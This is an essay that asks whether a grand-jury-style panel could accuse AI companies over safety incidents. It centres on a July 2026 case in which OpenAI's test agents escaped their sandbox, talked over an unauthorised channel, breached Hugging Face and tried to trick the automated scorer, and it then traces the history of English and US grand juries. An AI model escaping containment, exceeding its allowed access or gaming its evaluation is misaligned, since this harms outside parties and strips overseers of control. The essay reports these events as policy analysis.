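# Accusing without judging: could a grand-jury-style panel report AI safety incidents among competing developers?

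## The question, the main terms and the July 2026 incident

A grand jury is a group of citizens under oath who decide whether the suspicion against someone is strong enough for a criminal charge. A later trial, with a different jury and stricter rules of evidence, decides whether that person is guilty. Grand juries began in medieval England and survive today mainly in the United States.

Companies that build advanced AI have started to have accidents that harm outsiders. While OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI models in July 2026, the models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After an incident like that, somebody has to work out which company owes an explanation. An independent panel modeled on a grand jury could do this. It would receive and investigate reports of AI incidents and, where the evidence was strong enough, announce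 that a particular company had a case to answer. It would leave the question of fault to an adjudicator, meaning a court, a regulator or some other authority with the power to decide it.

The question is whether a panel could say that an AI company has a case to answer without judging the case itself. A grand jury can do this because a trial can usually settle the case afterwards. With AI there may be no trial, and the people best able to read the evidence often work for the accused company's competitors, who gain when it looks careless. Nobody has set up such a panel, and no published proposal seems to describe quite this one, so the design assessed here is hypothetical.

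### Reporting, accusing, explaining and judging

Suppose a tenant in a ground-floor flat rings the building manager to say that water is dripping through the ceiling and has ruined the carpet. The call is a report that something happened. It doesn't name anyone responsible, because the tenant may not know whether the water comes from the flat above, the roof or a pipe in the wall.

The manager then notices that the dripping starts whenever the upstairs neighbour runs the washing machine, and writes to the neighbour asking for an explanation. This letter is an accusation, a formal statement that the evidence against a named party is strong enough to require an answer. An accusation can be proper and still turn out to be wrong. The neighbour might reply, for example, that the manager's own contractor fitted the hose last month.

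A plumber takes the machine apart, finds that hoses of this make crack after five years, and recommends replacing every one in the building. People in aviation and other industries call this kind of work a no-blame investigation. It explains an accident to prevent the next one, without assigning fault or liability. The plumber may have a good idea who neglected the hose, but naming that person is not part of the job.

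Finally, a small-claims judge hears both sides and decides whether the neighbour must pay for the carpet. This is a verdict, a binding decision on guilt or liability made after the accused has had a hearing.

People often mistake an accusation for a verdict. If the manager pinned the letter up in the lobby, it would hurt the neighbour's standing whatever the judge decided three months later. But without a letter, the neighbour would never have to respond. An accusing panel is worth having only if it can put pressure on the accused to answer without most of its audience taking the accusation as a finding of guilt.

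### Incidents, near misses and frontier developers

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or failure of an AI system causes harm, which need not be physical. The Federation of American Scientists, in a proposal for a national reporting system, mentioned facial recognition that picks out the wrong person for arrest and trading algorithms that disrupt markets. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI incidents, treats the July break-in as direct harm to property and to an organisation's assets.

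A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes two events that preceded the July incident. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. Had the agents gone no further, both events would have been near misses, and outsiders would probably never have heard of them. A third event is harder to classify. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services, which is an incident if harm to the developer itself counts and a near miss if only harm to others does.

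A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, each of which can write, program, analyse data and do many other tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, but Hugging Face is not, because its main business is hosting models and datasets.

### What happened in July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI began internal tests to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, meaning that each copy used software tools to pursue a task through many steps on its own. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and it switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some agents escaped that environment. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and no human had directed it.

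Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that autonomous AI agents had carried out from beginning to end. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had told law enforcement about the attack but could not tell them whose agents were responsible. It wrongly assumed that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable model without any.

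OpenAI did not know either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) traces the sequence from OpenAI's later report. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the two companies discovered almost by accident on 20 July that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some credentials found in its investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

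On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified the source as two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

The scale became clear only on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and three outside researchers published a separate study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel OpenAI had never authorised, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI figures reported by Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

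In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and pointed out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that some of their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

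### Why the case suits the question

One AI company harmed another, but no public authority formally accused anyone until four months after the first disclosure. Hugging Face reported the incident on 16 July, OpenAI admitted its role five days later, and studies in August explained what had happened. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI failed to stop its agents and deceived the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld details from its investigators. No court has yet tested these claims.

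Unlike the panel, which would have no remedy to ask for, California's attorney general must win in court to get the changes the state wants at OpenAI (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The panel would still have to answer OpenAI's objection that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta had also admitted to break-ins, so anyone who accuses one of these competitors should be able to explain why the others are not accused.

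The case also shows how much the public depended on what the two companies chose to disclose. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argued in July that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident. One of the open questions it listed was whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. OpenAI had, in May and June, and outsiders learned the details when OpenAI published them. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, asked in Tech Policy Press what had happened between Hugging Face repelling the intrusion and OpenAI noticing it. That answer also came from OpenAI, whose *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own internal networks from 13 to 19 July.

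Each company released details when it was ready. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. When Hugging Face published a 23-page account on 29 July, OpenAI released an accompanying update of seven bullet points, by the count of Fortune (2026). There may be good reasons for caution during an investigation, but outsiders could not tell whether the reasons in this case were good.

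The explanation of why the agents attacked also changed. In July OpenAI described models that had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that most of the effort went into looking for clues to how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into passing them. A panel that accused OpenAI based on the July account would have named the right company but misstated the agents' main aim. This seems a good reason to keep an accusation short and to leave out motives unless the case depends on them.

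Hugging Face, the injured company, did not press the matter in public either. OpenAI's statement of 21 July quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as "grateful for the collaboration with OpenAI on this and other topics". OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models. Hugging Face may have been content with how OpenAI behaved. But a company that does business with the one that harmed it has reasons to stay on good terms, so a system that waited for victims to make accusations would miss some cases.

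The July incident was an easy case in one respect, because OpenAI and Hugging Face do not compete directly. If the agents had broken into Anthropic or Google instead, the victim would have had the expertise to build a detailed accusation and a commercial interest in making the breach sound as bad as possible. Some of this was already visible in the actual case. Arnold and Llerena noted that many of the useful questions about the breach came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

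### The nearest proposals are for accident investigators

Most people who want a new body for AI incidents want it to explain why the incidents happened. Their usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, recommends changes, and leaves liability to the courts. OODA Loop (2023) already expressed surprise at how seldom the NTSB model came up in the debate over AI regulation. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency that would investigate the root causes of incidents, with some access to the inner workings of the AI system involved. The agency could also order AI companies to improve their security, whereas the NTSB can only recommend changes, but it would cover only the most extreme threats to national security.

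The July break-in made such proposals more urgent. On 30 July, a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation, as MacKenzie announced in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Arnold and Llerena went further on 8 September in a Guardian article, summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

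An accusing panel would need much the same powers to obtain evidence as an investigator like the NTSB, but it would use the evidence differently. An investigator looking at the July incident might conclude that monitoring had failed and recommend better monitoring across the industry. The panel would name OpenAI and state that it had to answer to a particular authority for a particular suspected failure, without saying whether the suspicion was correct. That puts more pressure on the company than recommendations do, but engineers will probably say less to a body that can publicly accuse their employer.

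## How the medieval accusing jury worked

Jurors on the first English accusing juries lived near the people they named, and the king expected them to know the local talk before they arrived, so they did not have to extract evidence from anyone. Henry II organised these juries across the country in 1166 with the Assize of Clarendon, a set of orders to his judges and to the sheriffs, the royal officers who ran the counties. Historians trace the modern grand jury to the Assize.

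### Naming suspects under the Assize of Clarendon

Each county was divided into districts called hundreds, and each hundred contained several villages. Henry summoned twelve "of the more lawful men" from every hundred and four from every village (translation in Douglas and Greenaway 1981, *The Assizes of Clarendon and Northampton*). They swore to speak the truth. The king's officers then asked them whether anyone in their hundred or village was "accused or notoriously suspect" of being a robber, a murderer or a thief, or of sheltering one. The question covered the period since Henry came to the throne in 1154. In 1176 the Assize of Northampton added forgery and arson.

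The sheriff arrested the people the jurors had named. A lord could get his man out on bail by vouching for him within three days. If the king's judges were not coming soon, the sheriff took his prisoners to one of them, along with two local men who could explain the arrests. Each suspect swore he was innocent and then went to the ordeal of water, which put his oath to the judgment of God. Officials lowered him into a pool and judged him innocent if he sank and guilty if he floated. Under the 1176 rules, a man who failed lost his right hand and a foot and had forty days to leave the kingdom.

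According to Helmholz (1983), in *The Early History of the Grand Jury and the Canon Law*, the jurors reported whom the public suspected and were not asked to weigh evidence, or even to accuse anyone on their own account. The Latin phrase in the assize is *rettatus vel publicatus*, and the second word refers to public talk. An older translation, in the Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *Assize of Clarendon, 1166*, loses this sense with "cited or charged" and makes the jurors sound like prosecutors. A modern panel working to the medieval standard could accuse an AI company simply because people in the industry suspected it.

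Accusation and verdict were separate steps, but an accused person could be punished even after an acquittal. Henry ordered people who passed the ordeal but had a very bad name among their neighbours to leave England. They had to cross the sea within eight days, or with the first good wind after that. In 1176 he narrowed the rule to people accused of murder or some other base felony, and gave them forty days.

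The historians Richardson and Sayles argued in the 1960s that the surviving texts of both assizes were private compilations, not official records. According to Douglas and Greenaway, most modern scholars have criticised or rejected that view.

### Old custom or new procedure?

Historians disagree about how much of this Henry invented. F. W. Maitland, the Victorian historian of English law, regarded the accusing jury as an innovation. In 1941 Naomi Hurnard argued that Henry had mostly formalised old custom. A late tenth-century law code of King Ethelred had given twelve thegns (local landholders) a role much like that of an accusing jury, and English kings had been questioning groups of sworn men long before 1166.

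Helmholz collects several objections to Hurnard's argument. Accusing juries left almost no trace between Ethelred's code and the assize, which would be odd for such an important institution. People at the time described the assize as an enactment. Hurnard conceded that the assize's emphasis on public suspicion was new.

The strongest objection is that jurors' answers settled matters before the assize but only started cases under it. When earlier kings asked sworn men who had hidden a treasure, they took the answer as final and acted on it. Raoul Van Caenegem, one of Hurnard's critics, wrote of an earlier criminal inquest that the jurors' statement was "at the same time indictment and conviction". If the critics are right about this, Henry's main contribution was to stop accusers from also deciding guilt.

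He may have got the idea from the Church, whose courts tried ordinary people for offences such as adultery, blasphemy and usury. A church judge could prosecute without a named accuser, but only if there was public suspicion. If the suspect denied this, a group of sworn men from the parish decided whether it existed. In 1507, George Fullbyke faced a charge of adultery in the diocese of Chichester. He denied that people suspected him, the sworn men agreed, and the judge dismissed him. If they had disagreed, he would normally have had to swear that he was innocent and bring other people to swear that they believed him. Church lawyers also refused to count a rumour that came from a single person or from the suspect's enemies. That rule would matter a good deal if AI companies were reporting on their competitors.

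Van Caenegem thought Henry borrowed the idea of community accusation from older church practice, in reaction to churchmen who had begun prosecuting people on their own initiative. Helmholz thinks this is unfair to the church judges, who still needed public suspicion before they could act, but he agrees that Henry probably borrowed from them. The evidence is circumstantial, and many of the church records with the closest parallels date from centuries after 1166.

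### The trial jury replaces the ordeal

In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a meeting of church leaders under the pope, forbade priests to take part in ordeals. Ordeals had cleared more people than they condemned, according to the BBC's *Trial by ordeal*. They could not continue without the Church, so English judges needed another way to reach a verdict. *A Crossroads in Criminal Procedure* (2018) dates the introduction of the criminal trial jury to about 1220.

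The judges formed the new jury by adding men to the old one. *Was the Jury Ever Self-Informing?* (Klerman, 2003) describes how this worked at an eyre, a visit by royal judges to a county, which happened about every four years around 1200 and less often later. Four men and the reeve (a village official) from each of the four nearest villages joined the twelve men who had made the accusation, and all 32 gave the verdict together.

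Keeping the accusers on for the trial makes it look rigged, but dismissing them would have removed the people who knew most about the case. Jurors supplied most of the evidence. In the records of 1,300 cases from 1221 to 1286, Klerman found only 80 instances of testimony from anyone other than the parties, the jurors and the village representatives. Just 16 of those concerned an accusation of serious crime or somebody's guilt.

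Jurors sometimes acquitted suspects they had themselves accused, which Summerson (1996) mentions as an old puzzle in *Maitland and the Criminal Law in the Age of Bracton*. They did not contradict themselves if they first reported that people suspected a man and later, when the judge asked a different question, said that he had not done it.

Still, a man who has publicly named a suspect may not want to admit a mistake, and defendants began to object to being tried by jurors who had accused them. At a Yorkshire eyre in 1293–94, a man called Hugh, accused of rape, told the judge, "I consent to my peers, but not to the twelve who accused me". He had several jurors removed, and the others acquitted him. *Britton*, a law book from about the same time, allowed such objections. Musson (1997), in *Twelve Good Men and True?*, found challenges to jurors in at least fifteen court sessions between 1294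 and 1350. In 1352 Parliament wrote into statute the right of defendants to object to jurors who had accused them.

The statute made trials fairer but less well informed, because it kept the twelve people who often knew the most about the case off the trial jury. By the mid-fifteenth century, juries depended much more on evidence they heard in court. Klerman gives other reasons for this too, including a move to smaller, more frequent court sessions that local people were reluctant to attend. If an AI panel's members may not take part in the verdict, the adjudicator would likewise have to learn the technical facts from scratch.

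Once accusing had become a separate job, juries could accuse in two ways. William Lambarde, an Elizabethan lawyer whom Musson quotes, defined a presentment as the jurors' own denunciation of somebody, and an indictment as their finding that someone else's accusation was true. Both words are still used for grand juries.

### What the acquittals show

Most people who stood trial on these accusations escaped conviction. Green (1972), in *Societal Concepts of Criminal Liability for Homicide in Mediaeval England*, counted 160 people accused of homicide in one set of court records from six counties around 1370. Juries convicted 15, acquitted 74, and found that another 59 had killed in self-defence, which entitled them to a royal pardon. The rest already had pardons or went free for other reasons. In records from the 1420s, juries acquitted 84 people and condemned 20, not counting faulty charges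 and special verdicts such as self-defence.

Some of the four in five accusations that failed were certainly weak, but Green concludes that jurors were also protecting people who had killed but did not, in their view, deserve to hang. The weak accusations could start with a coroner, the official who investigated sudden deaths, who might base his report on what a few neighbours told him and record only the most serious version going round. The evidence for mercy comes from records of the 1420s, which distinguish murder, meaning a killing by stealth or ambush, from other deliberate killings. Among the main defendants, juries condemned 18 of the 35 accused of murder but only 1 of the 29 accused of other deliberate killings, although the law prescribed death for both. Green's later book, *Verdict According to Conscience* (Green, 1985), traces this mercy up to 1800.

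The murder cases are therefore a better guide to the quality of the accusations. About half of them failed, though some of those defendants may have been acquitted out of mercy. The records suggest that accusing somebody was easy and carried little risk. The accusers needed only a suspicion, and an acquittal did not by itself prove that they had done anything wrong.

An accusation could do serious harm before any trial. A homicide suspect could wait years in jail for the next eyre, and many fled rather than wait. Summerson examined the Gloucestershire eyre of 1221, which dealt with some 363 violent deaths from a period of nearly eighteen years. Courts had hanged 27 of the killers. Another 137 suspects were already outlaws or would become outlaws if they did not appear. An outlaw forfeited his goods, and his neighbours could arrest him on sight and kill him if he resisted. Most of the harm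 to these suspects came from the accusation itself, and they were tried only if they came back.

### Fines for silence and checks on malice

Neighbours often had good reasons to keep quiet about a crime, so the king's judges fined villages and juries that concealed one. At the 1221 eyre, a jury named two brothers as the killers of a man called William. The villages of Meon and Admington had not reported one of the brothers, Roger, and Admington had also falsely reported that William's widow, who had accused the brothers herself, was dead. The judges fined both villages even though further inquiry showed that Roger had been present but had not killed anyone. In Buckinghamshire in 1262, after two men had beaten a woman to death and somebody had buried her without telling the coroner, the judges questioned five jurors one at a time. Two prominent local men eventually paid twenty marks each (a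 mark was two thirds of a pound).

If jurors are fined for silence and need only suspicion to accuse, their safest course is to name everyone. The judges had to look for false accusations too, and they could compare what jurors told them with the written records of coroners and sheriffs. Summerson gives an example from Sussex in 1248. Jurors from Eastbourne reported that Remigius de Esthalle, whose body had turned up on the shore, had drowned himself. The coroner had seen nothing to suggest suicide. It then emerged that the men of Eastbourne hated Remigius and had hardly let anyone bury him in the cemetery. The man who had found the body wavered in his story, and it came out that Remigius had fallen off his horse into the sea.

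*Bracton*, a law book probably from the 1220s or 1230s, recommended another check. A judge who distrusted an accusation should ask the jurors who had told them about it, then who had told that person, and so on. The original source might be "some low and worthless fellow" whom nobody should believe. The same routine would make sense for an AI panel, since ten reports of the same incident may all come from one source.

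Victims could also accuse people themselves by bringing an "appeal" of felony, a private prosecution that they controlled. In a homicide case, a relative brought the appeal, as *Female Prosecutors in Thirteenth-Century England* explains. The accuser took a personal risk. Summerson mentions a Devon man who went to prison because his wife's appeal had failed.

A private accuser could also settle with the accused. *Settlement and the Decline of Private Prosecution in Thirteenth-Century England* describes how judges around 1200 let the accused go when the accuser lost interest, and how at various times later in the century they sent such cases to a jury anyway. In 1247 a Bedfordshire man named John accused Ivo Quarel and two others of wounding and imprisoning him, then refused to go on with the case. The judge jailed John and asked the jury what had happened. The jurors knew the two sides had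 settled, but they told the whole story. Ivo had hit John with a hatchet when John caught the three men fishing without permission. The men had then taken him by boat to Ivo's house, dragged him through a window, put stolen-looking linen on him and handed him to the sheriff as a thief. Ivo paid forty marks.

John's settlement did not mean that his case was weak, and this seems to have been typical. In Klerman's sample of thirteenth-century appeals, juries found the accused guilty of at least part of the charge in 78 per cent of the 89 cases that the parties had settled, compared with 71 per cent of those that the accuser pursued to the end. A panel should therefore not read much into how friendly OpenAI and Hugging Face were in public after the July 2026 break-in.

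An accused person who claimed the accusation was made out of spite could ask for the writ *de odio et atia* ("of hatred and spite"), a royal order for an inquiry into whether that was true. According to the Magna Carta Project, these inquiries often decided whether the accused was guilty instead, which is understandable because a spiteful accuser can still be right. The writ could be expensive, and officials might refuse to issue it. Clause 36 of Magna Carta, in the Magna Carta Project's translation, made the writ for an inquest "concerning life or members" free and forbade officials to deny it. This may not have been the same writ, but it was often used for the same purpose, to bring the accused before a jury.

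### Local courts without a trial jury

For minor offences, often no trial followed the accusation. Leet courts were local courts that met once or twice a year on a manor, a lord's estate, and dealt with matters such as brawls and drunkenness. They never acquired a trial jury. The accused could not dispute a leet presentment except in special cases, such as those involving freehold land. F. J. C. Hearnshaw, whose 1908 study became the standard work on these courts, wrote that a presentment was "more than a mere accusation" and called the jurors' power a tyranny.

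King (1980), in *Leet Jurors and the Search for Law and Order in Seventeenth-Century England*, thinks Hearnshaw was misled by his sources. Hearnshaw used tidy final records and manuals for court officials, while King used the rough paper books of leet courts in Lancashire and Yorkshire, in a set of records with 11,585 presentments. The rough books contain crossings-out, questions, changes of mind and notes of private settlements. At Prescot in Lancashire, about seventeen local officers, such as constables and ale tasters, handed in accusations on scraps of paper, and the jurors sifted them before entering any as presentments. On this evidence, the officers were the accusers and the jurors were closer to judges, although the final record does not show this.

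The stakes were also low. By the seventeenth century, leets had lost jurisdiction over all serious crimes to higher courts. Hearnshaw attributed the loss of cases involving life or limb to the leets' lack of procedural rules. At Prescot, the standard penalty for drawing blood was three shillings and fourpence.

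## How a grand jury accuses today

In the United States today, a prosecutor brings evidence to grand jurors, who vote on whether it justifies a criminal charge. They no longer name suspects from what they know of the neighbourhood. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody has to stand trial for a serious federal crime without a grand jury's approval. This requirement does not bind the states, and most let prosecutors bring charges without a grand jury.

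In October 2025 a federal grand jury in Chicago indicted six people, known as the Broadview Six, over a protest outside an immigration facility in nearby Broadview. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to impede a federal agent. Outsiders rarely learn how a grand jury reached its decision, but a judge later ordered the government to produce full transcripts in this case. That makes it a good case to follow, though it isn't typical, since several of the safeguards failed.

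### Choosing the jurors

The court draws the 16 to 23 members of a federal grand jury at random from a cross-section of the district. They must be adult citizens who have lived there for a year, but need no legal training. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Grand Jury* (2025) gives the usual oath, in which jurors swear to accuse nobody through "hatred, malice nor ill will" and to spare nobody through "fear, favor, or affection".

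This oath matters a lot because bias is not a ground for removing a grand juror. The drafters of the federal rules considered making it one and decided against it, apparently because they wanted grand jurors to be fair but not necessarily uninformed. The jury's size also helps limit the effect of bias. An indictment needs twelve votes however many jurors attend, which is three quarters of the minimum sixteen but barely half of the maximum twenty-three. A federal court explained in 1871 that the extra jurors stop a friend of the accused from blocking a charge and protect the accused from an enemy. On a panel of five AI specialists, one member's bias would have more influence.

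### Getting the evidence

Grand jurors can start an investigation without any evidence of a crime. They may act on a rumour, or just to reassure themselves that nobody is breaking the law. In practice the prosecutor runs most of the inquiry, choosing the witnesses, questioning them, advising the jurors on the law and drafting the indictment.

The prosecutor usually also issues the subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents, and can do so without the jurors' knowledge. A judge can jail a witness who disobeys without a good reason, for up to eighteen months or until the grand jury disbands. Witnesses may still refuse to incriminate themselves or to reveal confidential conversations with their lawyers. Courts have refused to give similar protection to conversations between patients and doctors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grand Juries* (2015).

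Anyone who receives a subpoena can ask a judge to cancel it as "unreasonable or oppressive". The recipient must normally show that there is no reasonable possibility that the material is relevant, which is very hard. Even so, *Zero Evidence*, Just Security's catalogue of failed federal investigations and prosecutions, counts at least 16 grand jury subpoenas that judges blocked or prosecutors withdrew under the second Trump administration. In March 2026 a judge cancelled two subpoenas to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, after finding that their main purpose was to pressure its chair, Jerome Powell, into lowering interest rates or resigning. An AI panel with the power to demand documents would need the same oversight from a judge.

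### Secret hearings without the defence

Under Rule 6 of the U.S. Code's *Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2023), the only people who may join the jurors during testimony are government lawyers, the witness, an interpreter if needed and someone to record what happens. No judge presides. The accused has no right to be there, and witnesses cannot bring their lawyers in. The prosecutors must leave before the jurors deliberate and vote.

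Jurors and prosecutors can be held in contempt of court for revealing what happened before the grand jury, but witnesses are free to talk. The drafters of the secrecy rule thought it unfair to stop witnesses from consulting a lawyer or an associate. If an AI panel copied this rule, an engineer who testified could tell their company what the panel had asked.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grand Jury Secrecy*, secrecy is meant to make it harder for suspects to flee or pressure jurors, encourage witnesses to speak fully, and protect innocent people. If the jurors decide against a charge, the public may never learn that they considered one. This is a large part of why it is tolerable to investigate people on a rumour. A panel that announced every inquiry into an AI company would need stronger grounds than a rumour to open one.

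Secrecy also protects prosecutors who misbehave. In the Broadview case, jurors refused to indict the first time, and the second attempt ended early. One juror asked whether the government got "unlimited tries". The third attempt produced an indictment. The prosecutor had vouched for the case, excused a juror who disagreed and communicated with jurors outside the room. Judge April Perry, who had read hundreds if not thousands of grand jury transcripts, said she had never seen such behaviour in one. After she ordered the transcripts, the government dropped the felony charge, and in May 2026 it dropped the remaining charges, after the six defendants had spent about seven months under accusation.

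### The vote and the trial

To indict, grand jurors must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the accused committed the crime. The Supreme Court has declined to express this standard as a percentage and has said that the belief need not be more likely true than false. To convict, by contrast, a trial jury must unanimously find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

Grand jurors may refuse to indict even when there is probable cause, and nobody can punish or overrule them. But prosecutors can then take the case back to the same jurors or to new ones, if the district's chief federal prosecutor approves.

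An indictment is a short document that names the accused, states the essential facts and identifies the crime clearly enough for the accused to prepare a defence. It need not set out the evidence or explain why the jurors found it convincing. A government lawyer must also agree to the prosecution, so grand jurors cannot force a trial on their own. The jurors return the indictment in open court, although a judge may keep it secret until the accused is arrested. At trial, the prosecution must present its case again, this time in public, and the defence can question the witnesses and call its own.

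### Why grand jurors are temporary

Ordinary federal grand juries serve for up to eighteen months, and a court can usually extend that by no more than six. Thomas Jefferson made the classic argument for temporary jurors in a letter of May 1793, when he was secretary of state (*The Works, vol. 7*). Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, wanted customs collectors to watch for Americans who broke the country's neutrality in the war between Britain and France, and to report to him in secret.

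Jefferson thought this would give a collector "a convenient weapon to keep down a rival". Even if no prosecution followed, the report would turn the government against a citizen who knew nothing about it and could not reply. He preferred grand jurors, who gave their information publicly, on oath and close to the home of the accused. A grand juror could not systematically persecute a neighbour he hated, "because he is not permanent in the office". *The Grand Jury Under Attack* (Younger, 1955) quotes a similar view from Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, who told jurors that their temporary authority helped put them "beyond the reach of fear or favor".

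Jefferson was fighting Hamilton over foreign policy at the time, so he had reasons to praise the alternative. His argument is also weaker now that grand jury hearings are secret and a permanent prosecutor chooses most of the cases. An AI panel could replace its members every eighteen months and still pursue a grudge if the same staff kept deciding whom to investigate. A farmer went back to his farm after jury service, but a specialist who served temporarily on the panel might go back to a competitor of the company they had just accused.

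### Do grand juries approve everything?

Sol Wachtler, a former chief judge of New York's highest court, said that any good prosecutor could get a grand jury to indict a ham sandwich. Federal figures seem to support him. In 2016, the last year the Justice Department published them, grand juries refused to indict 6 times in more than 150,000 criminal matters, or about 0.004 per cent. Not every criminal matter goes to a grand jury, so the refusal rate among cases they voted on must have been higher, though probably still tiny.

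This could mean that grand jurors approve whatever they see, or that prosecutors show them only strong cases. Jurecic, in *Trump's Crime Crackdown Isn't Holding Up in Court*, gives much of the credit to prosecutors, who usually know better than to present a weak case. Alan Feuer of the New York Times, quoted in AlterNet, mentions both prosecutors' tradition of bringing strong cases and their influence over the jurors.

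The second Trump administration has provided a rough test, because its prosecutors brought many cases that their predecessors probably would not have. By July 2026, Just Security had found at least 18 publicly reported refusals to indict, and others may be under seal. In August 2025, grand jurors in Washington refused three times to indict Sidney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting federal officers while she filmed an immigration arrest. Prosecutors then charged her with a misdemeanour, which does not require a grand jury, and a trial jury acquitted her in under two hours. Grand jurors also refused to indict Sean Dunn for a felony after he allegedly threw a turkey sandwich at a federal agent, and he was later acquitted of a misdemeanour. In February 2026, a grand jury refused to indict six members of Congress over a video about soldiers' right to refuse illegal orders.

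Grand jurors can refuse to indict, and the old figures were due in good part to prosecutors' restraint. It is less clear whether the jurors who refused were judging the evidence. Many refusals were in cities where the immigration crackdown was unpopular, and trial jurors from the same cities may have shared the grand jurors' politics. Still, some of the cases were weak. In Los Angeles, prosecutors dropped at least eight felony cases after immigration officers had given false or misleading testimony.

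Grand juries also approved cases that later failed. In October 2025, a grand jury indicted Letitia James, New York's attorney general, in a mortgage fraud case for which prosecutors had reportedly found too little evidence. A judge dismissed the indictment because the prosecutor who obtained it had no lawful appointment, and in December grand juries reportedly refused twice to indict her again. Such different results in the same matter do not suggest that grand juries screen cases very precisely.

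An AI panel's approval rate would be just as hard to interpret. If the panel endorsed 99 of every 100 accusations its staff proposed, the members might be approving accusations without scrutiny, or the staff might be proposing only well-supported ones. Outsiders would need to know which cases the staff had rejected.

### How the public can reach a special grand jury

Ordinary citizens can bring an allegation to a regular federal grand jury only through a prosecutor or a judge, either of whom may ignore them. In 1844 a Philadelphia judge held a man in contempt for writing to a grand jury about the governor's use of troops during a riot.

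Congress created a partial exception in 1970 with special grand juries. They were intended for organised crime but can investigate any federal crime in their district. Courts must summon them regularly in districts with more than four million people, and elsewhere if the attorney general certifies that crime in the district makes one necessary. They can sit for up to three years, sometimes longer, and can appeal if a judge tries to dismiss them early. They may also publish certain reports without charging anyone.

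Just Security's *Sword of the People* explains how the public can reach these jurors under section 3332(a) of title 18 of the US Code. If someone gives a federal prosecutor information about an alleged crime and asks the prosecutor to tell the grand jury, the prosecutor must do so. The prosecutor must also tell the jurors who made the allegation and what action the prosecutor has taken or recommends. The Senate had wanted to let people write directly to the foreman, but the American Bar Association persuaded Congress to keep prosecutors screening the allegations and require them to account for their screening.

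This would be a useful rule for reports of AI incidents. Staff could advise the panel that a report was worthless but could not withhold it, and the panel would know if it came from a competitor. The rule is hard to enforce, however. In 1985 a federal court in New York ordered a prosecutor to pass on some allegations, but later courts have held that members of the public generally cannot sue over a prosecutor's failure to do so unless they have suffered a concrete injury of their own. They can ask a judge to give the allegation to the jurors, though judges may be reluctant.

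### Why England abolished the grand jury

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called the grand jury "an engine of corruption", packed with gentlemen for the benefit of the upper classes. He also thought that a trained prosecutor could do its work better and more cheaply. Parliament did not agree for another century. In the meantime, magistrates held increasingly thorough hearings before trial, especially after reforms in 1848, so grand jurors ended up screening cases that magistrates had already screened.

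Parliament abolished almost all grand juries in 1933, mainly to save time and money, and removed the last remnant in 1948. The Congressional Research Service quotes a mock obituary by the American lawyer Nathan Elliff, in which the English grand jury "died in 1933 of inutility on a wave of economy". An AI panel would not be redundant at first, since no public body routinely screens accusations against AI companies, but it would become so if regulators started to hold their own preliminary hearings.

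### What depends on a later trial

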